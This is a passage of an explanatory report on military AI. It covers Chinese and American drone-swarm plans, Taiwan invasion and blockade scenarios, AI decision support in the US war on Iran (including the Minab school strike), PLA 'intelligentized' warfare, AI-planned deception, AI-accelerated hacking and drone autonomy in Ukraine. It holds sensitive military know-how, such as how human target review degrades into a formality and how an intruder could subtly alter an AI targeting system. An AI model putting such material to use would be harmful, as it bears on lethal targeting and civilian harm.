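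McCauley thinks such arguments could lead China to shift money from expensive ships and aircraft to swarms. Chen's simulations are a reason for China to be careful about this, because adding drones beyond a certain point did not necessarily help. The two results do not contradict each other, since one concerns a blockade and the other a battle between two air fleets, but a planner could not use the square law alone to decide when to stop buying drones.

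Other Chinese writers expect drones to work with crewed forces, not replace them. Senior Colonel Wu Minwen, despite his enthusiasm for swarms, wrote in 2023 that uncrewed units would coordinate with crewed ones in scouting, attack and support. Chai Shan, another participant in the PLA's debate, also expects crewed aircraft to remain. CNA's *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025) finds that China and the United States both plan to keep a pilot in the cockpit of their next fighters and have drones support the aircraft, an arrangement known as crewed-uncrewed teaming.

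The Chinese air force has shown the GJ-11 stealth drone flying with the J-20 fighter and the radar-jamming J-16D. Chinese commentators quoted by EurAsian Times suggest the drone could scout ahead in the most dangerous airspace, or stay close to the crewed aircraft and protect them. The pilots would not have to fly as near the enemy's missiles, but would be close enough to command the drone over a short radio link, which is harder to jam than one from a distant base.

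Some evidence suggests that this has moved beyond display. *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods*, a paper from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, describes a J-20 unit at Wuhu that helped test ways of penetrating air defences together with drones. Combat units began such work as early as 2024. The evidence about Wuhu is thin because it rests on one maintenance worker's claim. But the defence publisher Janes (2025) also judged from a military parade that specialised air force and navy units appeared to be adopting new uncrewed aircraft.

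China's purchases suggest that its leaders have not chosen quantity over quality. Morris and colleagues cite estimates that China's air force has more than 300 J-20 fighters, and that production of the newest version was on course to reach 120 a year by late 2025. The air force would be unlikely to buy fighters at that rate if it expected cheap swarms to make them obsolete.

### American plans and war games

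*The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) makes the boldest American claim, that swarms could make offensives viable again if commanders pair them with a clear operational concept. Jensen argues that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces in one place. An army that cannot do so has trouble breaking through a defended line. Jensen also explores how US forces might use swarms in Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics.

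In *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative*, Jensen (2023) calls himself a "shameless swarming enthusiast" and describes a decade of work that included ways to make enemies fire million-dollar missiles at thousand-dollar drones. *Achtung Swarm*, an article from Marine Corps University, goes further and proposes "swarm maneuver groups", formations of drones that would operate deep behind enemy lines much as armoured divisions once did.

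A swarm can destroy targets, but it cannot hold a town or accept a surrender. It might open a gap in the air defences around Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, but soldiers would still have to drive through that gap exposed to the other side's drones. Whether swarms favour the attacker probably depends on what the attacker has to do after the swarm strikes. In a war over Taiwan, where China would have to bring an army across open water, American planners mostly hope that swarms will favour the defender.

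David Ochmanek, a RAND researcher and former Pentagon official, describes one version of that hope in The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*. He imagines 1,000 drones flying over Taiwan and the Strait at just under the speed of sound. They look like F-35 fighters on radar, so Chinese crews have to use expensive missiles on them or let them through. Some carry jammers, and the others find ships and aircraft and pass on their positions, while the real F-35s stay back with their radars off, which makes them harder to find.

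When one drone detects what might be a destroyer, others view it from different angles and software combines the results. The network then assigns an incoming missile to that ship and suggests where on the hull to strike. At one war game, a sceptical umpire asked who would command hundreds of drones. Ochmanek replied, "Whoever commands the Uber drivers in Manhattan," meaning software. The comparison explains the idea well, but unlike Uber, the drone network would face an enemy trying to jam it and shoot down its drones.

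In a US Air Force war game in 2020, a swarm of this kind played a large part in China's defeat. The drones mostly served as sensors, although some could attack small ships. Later reports called the American victory "pyrrhic" because of the heavy losses of people and equipment.

War games by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have been less encouraging. CNAS (2024) found that geography puts the United States at a serious disadvantage. Chinese forces need to cross only 110 miles (about 177 kilometres) and can fly drones from hardened bases at home. American drones must travel much further, and drones with long range and endurance usually cost more. The report therefore recommends long-range drones that are "good enough". It also recommends autonomous drones to attack the invasion fleet.

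Chinese drones played a larger part in a later CNAS game. US forces on an outlying Japanese island and in the Philippines struggled against them in a simulated long war over Taiwan, according to C-UAS Hub's *Think tank warns US is unprepared for mass drone threats*. CNAS (2025) concluded that the United States was unprepared for present or future drone attacks.

These results are compatible, because the drones belonged to different sides and had different tasks in each game. War games are mostly a way to work out what would follow if certain assumptions were true. The Air Force game shows how useful a working swarm would be, but not that the swarm would work.

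### Defence against a swarm

Ditter explains that Chinese researchers divide defence against swarms into four functions. Detection finds and tracks the drones. A soft kill disrupts their communications, navigation or sensors, and a hard kill destroys the drones, their launchers or their control stations. Camouflage hides the real targets or creates false ones. A Chinese article from May 2024 arranges these functions in zones by distance. The table shows these zones and adds the time a drone would take to cross each one at 100 km/h and at 900 km/h. The first is the top speed 3DTested gives for China's Swarm II drones, and the second is close to the speed Ochmanek imagined.

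| Distance from the target | What the defenders do | Time at 100 km/h | Time at 900 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200 km | Track the swarm with satellites, radar and high-altitude drones; shell its launch sites | Varies | Varies |
| 200 to 50 km | Jam or deceive its communications; fire air-defence missiles | 90 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 50 to 5 km | Use directional jamming, microwaves, lasers, guns and armed drones | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
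| Less than 5 km | Fire everything at short range; use smoke and decoys | 3 minutes | 20 seconds |

Defenders should have plenty of time to respond to the slow drones if they have detected them. A ship's own radar will not detect small drones near the water until they are well inside the 50-kilometre line. Defence in the outer zones therefore depends on early-warning aircraft and reconnaissance drones, which the enemy will try to shoot down first.

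Microwave weapons are attractive at short range because one burst can damage the electronics of several drones without using a missile. Morris and colleagues report that the Chinese arms company NORINCO says its truck-mounted Hurricane 3000 can stop small drones and swarms at three kilometres. NORINCO suggests using it with lasers and conventional artillery. A drone flying at 100 km/h would take almost two minutes to cover that distance, but one at 900 km/h would take only 12 seconds.

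The PLA Navy is also practising with weapons it already has. At the start of its 2026 training year, one unit used several attack drones as a mock enemy. The drones flew very low towards targets at sea in repeated waves, and the defenders responded with shipborne missiles and other interceptors. The exercise gives crews good practice but does not solve the problem of running out of missiles.

### A landing on Taiwan, from both sides

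China would probably begin an invasion by bombarding Taiwan's radars, airfields and missile launchers. Cheap aircraft could help by drawing fire. A 2022 *PLA Daily* article cited by Ditter described how Azerbaijan turned old An-2 transport planes into decoys in 2020. Armenian air-defence crews revealed their positions when they switched on their radars or fired at the planes. China may be planning something similar. *Satellite Imagery Suggests a New Operational Concept for China's Airpower* (Aita, 2026) traces obsolete fighters that have appeared along the coast opposite Taiwan. If flown without pilots, these aircraft could also serve as decoys.

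Taiwan's crews would have to decide whether to use up missiles on aircraft that might be decoys or let through some that might not be. According to Fang (2026), in *Taiwan should adopt hellscape drone strategy to deter China's invasion*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) of CNAS advise Taiwan to avoid losing the war at this stage by concentrating on surviving the bombardment instead of trying to blunt it. Taiwan would then attack the Chinese fleet with conventional weapons and thousands of drones while it was crossing and landing. Pettyjohn and Campbell call this attack a "hellscape".

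Chinese missiles could cause the hellscape to fail before any ship sailed, by destroying the warehouses where Taiwan keeps its drones or cutting the roads and communications that the crews need. Dispersing the drones among many small sites would protect them better, but it would make it harder to launch large numbers at once, and drones launched a few at a time are much easier to shoot down.

American forces would also have trouble at this stage. Ochmanek said the United States had not solved the threat of Chinese missiles to its air bases, and that even modest salvos could overwhelm the defences. Drones that need no runway would help, but Okinawa is about 600 kilometres from Taiwan and Guam about 2,700, so a drone based on either island needs far more fuel than one launched from Taiwan. The drones would also have to be in place before the invasion, since Ochmanek thought the United States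 and its allies might have only a week to ten days to defeat it.

#### The crossing

A landing ship travelling at 15 knots would need more than six hours to cross 177 kilometres of water. The crossing is the defenders' best opportunity because the ships are large and cannot hide. Taiwan's shorter-range drones would have to wait until the fleet came closer, but its longer-range drones, missiles and drone boats could attack throughout.

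China would want its own swarm around the fleet, but range is a problem for China too. The Swarm II has a top speed of 100 km/h and an endurance of "more than an hour". At that speed it would need an hour and three-quarters to cross 177 kilometres, and about 80 minutes even at the Strait's narrowest point. It might manage a one-way trip, but it would have little time left to search. To get such drones over Taiwan's beaches, China would probably have to launch them from ships or aircraft, which would be valuable targets. China's larger drones can easily fly that far, but they cost more, and China would have fewer of them to lose.

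A 40 km/h headwind would slow the same drone to 60 km/h over the water, and it would need almost three hours to cross. Strong winds are common in the Strait in winter. But bad weather would hurt the defenders less than it might seem, because China chooses when to sail, and a sea too rough for drone boats would probably be too rough for landing craft. A calm, foggy day might be the worst for Taiwan. China's ships could sail by radar and satellite navigation, while cheap drones with only a camera would have trouble finding them. However, fog would also weaken China's laser weapons.

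RAND researchers compared eight classes of radio and several levels of jamming, and concluded that drones no more than ten kilometres apart could keep communicating in the 5G band even near powerful jammers. Short distances help because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. A jammer 100 kilometres away needs a hundred times the transmitting power of a drone ten kilometres away for its signal to arrive at the same strength. The drones would also process images on board, so each would need to send only about a tenth of a megabyte per second.

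The result depends on the drones staying close together. If each of 1,000 drones covers a square ten kilometres across, they cover about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Taiwan and the Strait combined. If China shot down half of them, evenly across the area, the average distance between neighbours would rise to about 14 kilometres, which is beyond RAND's limit. The remaining 500 could close up again, but they would then cover only half the area. The plan could still work, because most of the ships would be in a few places, but the swarm would need steady replacements, which would have to come from the bases that China is bombing.

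China would run short of missiles too. Its largest destroyer, the Type 055, has 112 vertical launch cells. With one missile per cell, nine of these ships would have to fire all their missiles to shoot once at each of 1,000 drones, leaving none for the American aircraft and missiles behind them. Ochmanek hopes the drones will use up China's missiles in this way. Chinese commanders could respond by ignoring some drones, using guns and microwaves at close range, or bringing more missiles on other ships. Drones that imitate F-35s more convincingly are harder to ignore, but the equipment this requires raises their price.

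#### The beaches and after

Taiwan's cheapest drones become useful near the shore, where flights are short, pilots can be close by, and troops are moving from ships into small craft with little protection. The short distances also help China's defences, since its jammers and short-range weapons would arrive with the fleet. But a Chinese commander would have to use jamming carefully, because the 2020 landing plan also relies on Chinese swarms over the beach, and strong jamming could cut their links along with those of Taiwan's drones. A tired gunner, or a recognition program trained on clear pictures, might also confuse the two sides' drones.

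If the first landing did not settle the war, supplies would decide how long either side could continue. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan* reports that Taiwan's government proposed to buy more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 drone boats under a special budget running to 2033. Taiwan may get fewer. Jessica Liao and Kyle Marcrum wrote for the US Army War College in June 2026 that the legislature had blocked a major defence budget for six months and then passed a smaller one. Even 200,000 drones would not last long if crews used several thousand a day, and an island under attack could not count on importing more. China could keep making them but, as the *PLA Daily* article recognised, would still have to get them to the troops. In this war, that would mean moving them across water.

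#### A blockade instead

China may prefer not to land on Taiwan's main island. The CNAS plan also covers a quarantine or blockade to cut off Taiwan's trade and energy, or the seizure of one of its smaller islands. The drone blockade Chen simulated would spare Chinese crews the risk of patrolling close to Taiwan, and large drones can stay in the air far longer than a pilot can stay alert. But drones can only track, warn or sink a merchant ship and cannot easily board and search it, so China would probably still need coastguard or navy ships to enforce a quarantine or blockade without an open attack.

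Those ships could stay further out than a landing fleet, beyond the reach of many of Taiwan's cheap drones. Taiwan's longer-range drones could hit them, but its government would first have to decide whether to fire on a coastguard cutter that had only turned back a gas tanker.

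## What changes when AI finds targets, plans strikes and attacks networks?

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. AI can now do some of the work at every step, mostly through decision-support systems in headquarters. The United States relied heavily on one of these systems in its war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

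### The kill chain, step by step

The American system, the Maven Smart System, comes from the software company Palantir and grew out of Project Maven's work on drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system now merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield. It then proposes which unit should strike a target, from which direction and with which munition. The table follows a target, such as a missile launcher on a truck, through the six steps of the American kill chain.

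| Step | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search images and signals for possible launchers | Decide what to look for and where to send the sensors |
| Fix | Combine reports to identify the truck and give its position | Confirm that it is a launcher and a lawful target |
| Track | Follow the truck and update its position | Decide whether it is worth a sensor's time |
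| Target | Rank it against other targets and propose a unit, weapon and route | Decide whether to attack and what risk to civilians to accept |
| Engage | Pass the plan to the unit and guide the weapon | Give the order |
| Assess | Read damage reports and propose the next targets | Judge whether the attack achieved anything |

Much of the time saved probably comes from moving faster between steps. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. In Maven they can choose a target and a plan to strike it on one screen. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, credits AI with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. Intelligence that used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach an American cockpit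 now takes two or three seconds. This faster delivery can save a crew from an Iranian missile without helping anyone choose a target, so it is one of the less worrying uses of AI in the war.

Maven also draws on a large language model, which was Anthropic's Claude when the war began. Commanders could ask for a list of targets of one kind, such as radar stations, ranked by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The difference may be small, because a point of interest near the top of a ranked list is likely to become a target. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, the Pentagon is reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether strikes are legal. That would be a bigger change than producing target lists faster, because legal review is one of the checks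 on the software's other recommendations.

### When approval becomes a formality

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, the total passed 13,000 in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. These rates don't show how long people spent on each target, because many officers work at once and planners had prepared many of the targets long before the war, though somebody still had to check them.

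Suppose ten officers each need 20 minutes to check a proposed target properly. Together they can check 30 an hour. If the software proposes 60 an hour, 240 targets will still be unchecked after an eight-hour shift. The commander could find ten more trained officers or drop some targets, but it is easier to let each check shrink to ten minutes, which can happen without anyone announcing the decision or even noticing they made it.

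Trust in the software makes the shorter check feel safe. If 98 of every 100 proposed targets are sound, an officer who approves them all will be right 98 per cent of the time, and a careful colleague will spend most of the day confirming correct proposals. But 20 of every 1,000 targets would be wrong. If careful checks catch 15 of those and hurried checks catch five, hurrying lets through ten more mistaken strikes. With 2,000 targets, it would let through 20 more, even if the software's error rate stayed the same.

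Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become a "mere formality" for this reason, according to Klare. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, calls the time available for review "exceedingly small". He adds that software now combines so much of the intelligence that one design flaw can have outsized effects.

More time does not always help. An officer who has an hour but only the software's summary to read can check whether the summary makes sense, but needs a separate source, such as a new photograph, to check whether it is true. Testing the reviewers might also help. Airports add fake weapons to some X-ray images to keep baggage screeners alert, and a headquarters could do the same with false targets if it had a very reliable way of removing them before anyone fired.

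### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* reports 156 deaths, including more than 120 children. Other counts range from 157 to more than 170. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of a military base. Guided weapons also hit 12 structures in the compound.

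The reports largely agree that the original mistake was in US target records, which still listed the school as a military building. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The analyst's tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Officers reportedly worked out the strike coordinates from the outdated record without checking it against current images, according to Just Security.

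Reporters and their sources disagree about how much AI contributed to the school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign in March, who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that US forces had built up over decades. People would normally have looked at the compound again in the last day or two before the strike, but without an older image for comparison, they would have had little reason to notice the new walls and separate entrance. Officials also told The New York Times that human error was more likely than a failure of new technology.

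In October, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. Its sources were involved in the internal review, so they were better placed to know than Albergotti's. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. Maven took in the outdated record and included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some staff at Cooper's headquarters trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role.

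*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision.

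These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People recorded the building wrongly and failed to correct the record, and Maven then seems to have repeated the mistake. It is still unclear whether its recommendation made a difference. If the compound had been on the list for decades, planners might have struck the school anyway. If officers skipped a check because they trusted the software, Maven contributed to the deaths even though it worked as its makers intended. A person made the final decision, but that doesn't settle the question, because the person may have had no other information.

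The Pentagon's findings might settle the question, but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. Bloomberg had reported that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon also delayed a separate intelligence review. It is still unclear whether the headquarters carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

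Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school. That may be true, but only if someone sets up the software to do the search. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), again relaying Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes the Pentagon and Palantir have since made to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself.

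Removing the software would not solve the problem either. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, under pressure, believed it was diving at them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it simply copies what militaries already do. Lewis worries more about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than about whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

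### What the speed achieved

Cooper has said that US forces met their military objectives in under 40 days, and by July he had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil tankers. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that strategic air power failed again, even with help from AI.

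This is weak evidence against AI in the kill chain. Bombing alone has seldom made a government give in, and there was no good reason to expect faster bombing to change that. The war is also a poor guide to how Maven would perform against China, which could do far more than Iran to jam American communications, attack satellites and break into networks. Those attacks are central to Chinese plans.

### Intelligentized warfare

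The PLA calls the form of war it expects AI to produce "intelligentized" warfare. PLA writers present it as the stage after "informatized" warfare, in which computer networks connected forces that people still directed. AI would now help interpret sensor data, plan attacks and control uncrewed weapons. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* describes the aim as combining immediate awareness of the battlefield with precision strikes and psychological operations.

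The PLA also sees a modern armed force as a system of systems, in which sensors, headquarters and weapons depend on one another. It hopes to disable an opponent by striking the links between these parts instead of destroying the weapons one by one. For example, an attacker facing an air-defence unit with eight launchers and one radar could hit the radar, which the launchers need to find targets, rather than all eight launchers.

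The same reasoning applies to a long-range attack. An American strike on a Chinese ship might need a drone to spot the ship, a satellite to relay the report, a headquarters to assign a missile and a radio link to update the missile in flight. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain works about 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If Chinese jamming cuts the satellite's success rate to 30 per cent, the chain's falls to about 22 per cent. Adding a second relay that is equally unreliable but independent of the first would raise that to about 37 per cent, which is why American planners want several routes for every message.

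*What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, says the PLA could use AI to identify the weak points in an opponent's system and recommend strikes on them. This is harder than hitting a radar, because China would have to work out in peacetime how American forces pass information, and the Americans could switch to hidden backups on the first day of a war. The Atlantic Council's *Information fires* (2026) likewise describes countering an adversary's command, sensing and targeting systems as a critical priority for US forces.

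The Chinese arms company Norinco has built its Intelligent Precision Strike System around a kill chain. In a PLA exercise, the system sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, drew up strike plans and carried out follow-up strikes. A company video at the 2024 Zhuhai air show indicated that almost everything except the orders to fire was automated. An officer still gives those orders, but the software has found the target and drawn up the plan, so approval could become a formality here too. As with China's swarm tests, the exercise and the video are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a war.

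Chinese researchers are also trying out language models for intelligence work. Takshashila reports that university-affiliated teams have built military models on those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The teams give these models public information, intercepted signals, satellite images and reports from human sources, and the models write assessments, recommendations and early warnings for commanders. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the PLA can use them without a contract, whereas the Pentagon needed one with Anthropic. The Minab strike points to one danger in using such models, which is that a fluent summary can make seven-year-old information look current.

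Takshashila finds that the PLA expects more of AI than it has demonstrated, and notes that PLA writings often treat AI as a quick way to make up for a lack of combat experience. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Software can give its commanders faster advice, but they would have little combat experience to judge it by. Some Chinese writers share this concern. Wang Ronghui, a well-known PLA scholar, argues that winning still depends on human initiative and creativity.

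### Hiding from the machines

In *Military Deception*, RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) suggest that AI might help the side that hides more than the side that searches. They quote and argue against a 1990s prediction by an American military leader that by about 2025 it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the surface of the earth.

Their central idea is the "fog of war machine", software that plans deception. An army would start with a detailed model of how its own forces look to enemy cameras, radars and radio receivers. The software would then combine decoys, fake radio traffic and movements of real equipment, timed for when no satellite was overhead, so that the enemy could not tell which signs to believe. It could protect a tank without making it invisible, by making 50 other places look as if they held one.

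The hider starts with an advantage because it knows what is real and can study its own equipment closely. The searcher has to train its software on whatever examples it can collect, and Geist and Blumenthal suggest that the hider could spoil even those by adding signs of fakery to its real signals. They also point to a technique in which one neural network produces fakes while another tries to detect them, and both improve. The technique is known for producing fake photographs, but it could also convincingly imitate how a missile battery appears to a sensor.

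Suppose an army has ten real launchers and 90 decoys. The enemy's software recognises nine out of ten real launchers but mistakes one decoy in ten for a launcher. It will flag nine launchers and nine decoys, so if the enemy fires one missile at each, half will be wasted. With 990 decoys, it will flag nine launchers and 99 decoys, and more than nine missiles in ten will be wasted. The enemy can respond by checking each flagged target with a different kind of sensor. If that sensor is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first one's, the two together cut the 99 false targets to about ten and still find about eight of the launchers. The army therefore needs decoys that match real launchers in appearance, heat and radio signals, and every improvement makes them more expensive.

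Burdette and colleagues, whose RAND report is the source of the comparison between cheap and superior aircraft, agree that AI will not make the battlefield transparent. One reason they give is that when several sensors each report several objects, software has to work out which reports refer to the same object. With three sensors and ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports. Adding ten decoys raises that number to roughly 6 followed by 36 zeros. Computer scientists call this problem NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that will always find the best answer in a reasonable time.

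An NP-hard search problem may still have approximate answers that are good enough. Planning the shortest route for a delivery van is also NP-hard, and delivery companies manage with approximations. But a hider could look for arrangements that the searcher's approximations get wrong, and delivery companies face no such opponent. ScienceBlog also relays a simpler point from the RAND report that seems stronger, that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

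Geist is one of the RAND report's seven authors, so the report's agreement with the 2019 article is not independent support. Geist and Blumenthal also explain that deception has not already dominated war because it takes effort that could go into fighting, and it leaves the side using it worse off if the enemy sees through it. A fog of war machine might make deception easier to plan, but someone would still have to build and move the decoys.

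Hiding also works only for some targets. An airfield on Okinawa or a shipyard in Shanghai cannot move, and an enemy can photograph it for years before a war. AI-planned deception would better protect truck-mounted launchers, small drone units and mobile headquarters. If Geist and Blumenthal are right, a war between great powers might begin with the rapid destruction of fixed targets, then slow down as each side used up missiles on targets that might not be there.

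### Headquarters and the front

Burdette and colleagues think mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them, will survive the adoption of AI. They don't expect AI that can take in the whole battlefield to lead to a single headquarters directing everything, or AI on board each weapon to lead to swarms and small units deciding for themselves.

Their reason is that commanders lack information more than thinking power. A destroyer's crew can see that smoke is hiding the harbour entrance, while headquarters may know that the submarine due to help them is a day late. Better software helps both use what they know, but it does not give either of them the information that only the other has.

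This argument would be much weaker if communications were perfect, since the destroyer could send everything it saw to headquarters. It becomes stronger the more the two sides attack each other's communications links, as both plan to do. An army whose local commanders were used to waiting for instructions would then be in trouble. This could be a particular problem for the PLA, which has to fit its AI tools into a centralised command structure. American generals may also be tempted to interfere with local commanders, because a system that shows them every target on one screen makes it easy.

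AI also changes the work of headquarters staff. In *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) finds that commanders and their staffs spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging how uncertain it is. This would be an improvement if they kept the time they saved, but Atlantic Council researchers warn that compressed timelines can impair people's judgment. They also warn that flooding a decision-support system with poor data can add to the fog of war for the commander using it.

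### Attacks on networks

Militaries could automate cyber operations, such as breaking into an opponent's computers to spy on them or shut them down, sooner than most other kinds of attack because the weapon and the target are both software. A program can rehearse against a copy of the target thousands of times, with immediate feedback and no losses when it fails. This makes rehearsal less expensive than it is with drones. The main limits are that important military networks are often cut off from the internet and that an attacker seldom has an exact copy of them.

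AI models became much better at hacking in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Faster exploitation increases the danger to anyone slow to repair known flaws. Armed forces are often slow because they keep ships and aircraft in service for decades. Quick repairs carry a risk too. The Associated Press reported in November that the US director of national intelligence had attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

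Burdette and colleagues nevertheless think defenders may gain most in the long run. At present an attacker needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect every line. AI could remove many flaws before anyone installs the software. But a program with 1,000 flaws that loses 99 per cent still has ten, and an attacker needs only one. The defender benefits if those ten are so hard to find that most attackers give up, but a great power's cyber forces would keep looking the longest. New software would also benefit first, and a war in the next few years would involve a lot of old software.

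The AI systems also give an attacker something new to break into. ScienceBlog compares taking over an opponent's AI security monitor to receiving the keys to the whole network. A targeting system would be just as tempting. If an intruder shut it down, officers would notice and go back to slower methods, but if the intruder changed only a few coordinates, the officers might still approve the strikes.

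## What has the war in Ukraine shown about autonomous weapons?

Most attack drones in Ukraine still have a pilot. The autonomy that both armies use every day usually lasts less than a minute, and it spread mainly because of jamming.

### From jamming to autonomy

An FPV drone depends on two radio links, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and one that carries video back. As both armies put jammers on vehicles and in trenches, the links began to fail near the target. A jammer on a truck is strongest near the truck, which is also where the pilot's signal is weakest, because the drone is far from the pilot and has often dropped low enough for trees or a hill to get in the way. A pilot could fly ten kilometres without trouble and lose the video 200 metres from the target.

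Terminal guidance can steer a drone over the last few hundred metres to its target, provided the pilot can mark the target while the link still works. By late 2023, videos of strikes by Russia's Lancet drones showed a box locking onto vehicles. By 2024, Ukrainian companies were selling guidance modules for small drones.

Defenders answered with stronger jammers, which cut the link farther from the target. The pilot then has to lock on from a greater distance, where a truck may be only a few pixels wide and the software can start tracking a bush instead. This created demand for software that can recognise a truck rather than follow a patch of pixels. Satellite navigation is jammed too, so some drones now navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. Drone pilots have also become prime targets for both armies, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely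 by AI* (Kramer, 2026), and this is another reason to want drones that need no pilot.

A drone with all these abilities can fly without an antenna, so defenders can't stop it by jamming its radio link. They have to shoot it down, catch it in a net or burn out its electronics. The Cipher Brief, an American national security news site, describes a test in August 2025 in which a microwave weapon called Leonidas brought down 49 quadcopters at once.

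Autonomy is not the only way to overcome jamming. Both sides also steer drones through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Arab News' *The age of robotic warfare has arrived* reports that these drones can hit targets up to 30 kilometres from the front. The pilot sees a clear picture until impact and can still call off the attack. But the spool adds weight, the cable can snag, and every drone still needs a pilot. Armies that are short of pilots or want to strike further than a cable can reach have the most to gain from autonomy.

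### How much terminal guidance helps

The most quoted hit rates come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Bondar published with CSIS in 2025. It puts the hit rate at 10 to 20 per cent for manually controlled drones and 70 to 80 per cent for drones that can steer themselves. An army needs, on average, nearly seven drones for each hit at 15 per cent and between one and two at 75 per cent.

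These figures seem to be estimates from people who build and fly the drones, not from a controlled comparison. Researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Up to 40 per cent would then have reached them, so guidance might only double the hit rate. The best crews may also get new equipment first, which would make it look more effective than it is. Guidance also cannot help a drone that is shot down before its pilot has locked on.

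A Ukrainian trial in 2026 is better documented. Шподарева (2026) reports in *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* that the defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, tested drones from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass, and six of the seven companies passed.

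A drone that hit half the time would have an even chance of passing this test. If all seven were that poor, six or more would pass only about 6 per cent of the time, so the guidance is probably better than that. But the trial involved no more than 21 attempts, too few to distinguish a hit rate of 60 per cent from one of 80. The published account mentions no jamming and no unguided drones flown for comparison, so it is unclear how much the guidance helps. A pilot controlled the drone until it locked on to the target, despite the article's headline that drones with AI find and destroy targets themselves. At 60 km/h, the drone would then have flown by itself for about 30 seconds.

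The ministry also says that AI-guided hits have risen tenfold since the start of 2026, and that its forces use more than 70 types of system with AI and machine vision. The rise shows that terminal guidance has spread, but it is weak evidence of better accuracy, because ten times as many guided drones would produce ten times as many hits at the same hit rate.

### What the two armies have fielded

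Some of the most widely used AI runs outside the drones themselves. Ukraine's Avengers software searches video from drones and fixed cameras for military equipment, and in 2024 it was flagging about 12,000 targets a week. At that rate it would flag more than 600,000 a year, far more than the number of vehicles Russia had in Ukraine, so it must have counted many of them repeatedly. The figure also doesn't show how many flags were false alarms or how many led to an attack.

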